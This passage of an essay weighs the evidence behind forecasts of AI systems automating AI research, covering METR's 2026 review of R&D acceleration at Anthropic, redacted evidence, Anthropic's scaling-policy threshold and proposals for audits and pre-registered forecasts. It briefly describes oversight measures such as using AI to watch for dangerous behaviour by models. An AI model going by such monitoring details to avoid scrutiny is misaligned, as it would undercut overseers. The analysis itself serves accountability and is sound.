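Clark's May essay contained both testimony and data, and only the testimony needs discounting. Anyone could look up the rising SWE-Bench scores he reported, and they would have been the same if an investor betting on a fall in share prices had quoted them.

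Clark chose which tests to mention, and the antidepressant trials show how misleading a selection of accurate results can be. But most of the tests he left out are public, unlike the drug companies' missing trials, so a critic who thinks he picked flattering tests can look up the rest.

The step from the test scores to "at least 60% by the end of 2028" depends on Clark's judgement. It assumes that the trends will continue and that AI research is mostly the sort of work these tests measure. Readers can examine that reasoning, as Herbie Bradley did when he questioned whether models would acquire the taste needed to run a research programme. They have to take Clark's word for anything he knows from working at Anthropic, but this may be a small part of his case, since he said that he relied mainly on public information.

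A reader should also avoid counting the data twice. Someone who has looked at the test scores and moved from 30% to 45% has already used most of the evidence behind Clark's forecast of 60%. That forecast should move the reader further only to the extent that Clark's judgement or private knowledge adds something, which may not be much given his stake in the matter.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

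In the autumn, outsiders saw some of the private evidence. METR, the non-profit group whose measurements Clark had cited, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

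Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a score that combines the results of many tests. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed, and that most of these alternatives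 fitted the data about equally well. When models from all developers were included, the estimate was 1.4. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, mostly by helping people do research. Staff polled informally on Slack said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much, because an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

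This evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, which many people doubted in May. It gives less support to Clark's forecast of a system that would do the whole job, because METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

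About two weeks later, OpenAI published research on its own models. Mother Jones, which considered OpenAI's data richer, reported that the research showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. The doubling may therefore be specific to Anthropic or to METR's method. OpenAI's result also counts against the view that AI companies always exaggerate, since a modest figure about self-improvement is unlikely to excite investors.

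### A company that understated its own speed

On the same day, METR released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied 1.97.

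The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

This is hard to explain as simple hype. In August Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus it filed two months later as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. Anthropic could have rounded up its internal figure of 1.97 to impress investors with the speed of its research, but it published a description that made the research sound slower. In the earlier arithmetic, this counts as a case where a speaker with a financial interest didn't make an exciting claim it had some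 grounds to make.

But Anthropic also had a reason to report a speedup below two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has helped double the pace of progress, so that two years' worth takes one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do by then, including recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and models. Those plans cost money and slow people down. A critic could therefore argue that the company exaggerates the distant future, which commits it to nothing, and plays down present progress to avoid having to act. That theory fits the August report better than simple hype does, and it implies that readers should trust Anthropic's reassurances less, as well as its forecasts.

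In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed with that rating because of evidence that had appeared since, but judged that the report did not adequately support it. The staff survey behind the report was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

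On 10 November, five days after METR's two publications, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its share-sale documents that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this judgment on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had done. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The rule is sensible because test scores show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them may add its safeguards too late.

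Meyboom's readers will find the timing familiar, because the same amendment set the price range for the shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that price range. An investor who hopes for recursive self-improvement would have been pleased to read that Anthropic expected its progress to double. But companies do not usually put their advertising in legal documents and surround it with unflattering admissions. Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. The two earlier versions of the filing had also become less flattering on a related point. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in November it admitted that this had already happened.

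Whatever the motive, the statement adds less evidence than it seems to. Anthropic treats the threshold as met because of what it expects from future models, so the statement is itself a forecast, made by a company with a stake in it and based on data that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anyone who discounts Clark's forecast should discount this one for the same reason.

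### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

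The redactions are less damaging than the missing antidepressant trials. Drug companies could withhold a disappointing result entirely, whereas Anthropic could redact METR's evidence but not its main conclusions. METR also kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. So readers can be fairly sure that METR believes the figure of about two, but they cannot check whether it is right. Another group might have read the same data differently, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

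Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR, whose independence has limits. It took no payment from Anthropic, and none of its employees owned Anthropic shares. But it used free computing tokens from the company, and one co-author received and declined a job offer there during the project. METR also acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

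Anthropic could also decide what METR looked into. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's own published figure, that about 6% of the computing used for AI research went to safety in one week of July. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

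### Depending less on the companies' word

An evaluator with full access would help most. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The company now plans to give six METR employees roughly the access its own staff have, but it compares such evaluators to bank examiners, who do not need a bank's permission to look at its books. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's own trust had not used its authority to order an outside review of the August report.

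Turner and colleagues could expose the missing antidepressant trials because drug companies had to give the FDA everything. A public agency could likewise hold METR's complete report without publishing it all immediately. Its own experts could check the reasoning, and it could release the sensitive parts a year or two later, when competitors would have little use for them. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the report, which would be quicker.

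Forecasts would be easier to judge if companies attached dates and tests to them. Clark's has a date and a probability, which is more than most warnings about AI have. But "a better version of itself" is vague. Someone would have to specify how much better, on which tests, with how much computing power, and whether an engineer may restart the process when it crashes. Otherwise, in January 2029, Clark and his critics could both claim to have been right.

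Even a clear result would be weak evidence of Clark's skill as a forecaster. If the event happens, he will have given it twice the probability that a sceptic at 30% did, so an observer should only double the odds that Clark is the better judge. A series of smaller forecasts would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic could, for example, publish its prediction of how much of its research and development work Claude will lead next August. It estimates that the share was 26% this August, up from less than 1% in February. It could leave any forecasts it considers sensitive sealed with METR, to be opened once the date has passed.

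Evidence from medicine suggests that commitments made in advance can change results a great deal. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, and only two of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Other things changed in those years, and existing treatments may have become harder to improve on, but the fall from 57% to 8% is large enough to take seriously.

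Forecasters could also disclose what they own. Clark's newsletter readers know that he works at Anthropic, but they would learn more from a rough statement of how much of his wealth depends on its share price. But disclosure alone has a poor record. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up, and some of the advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.
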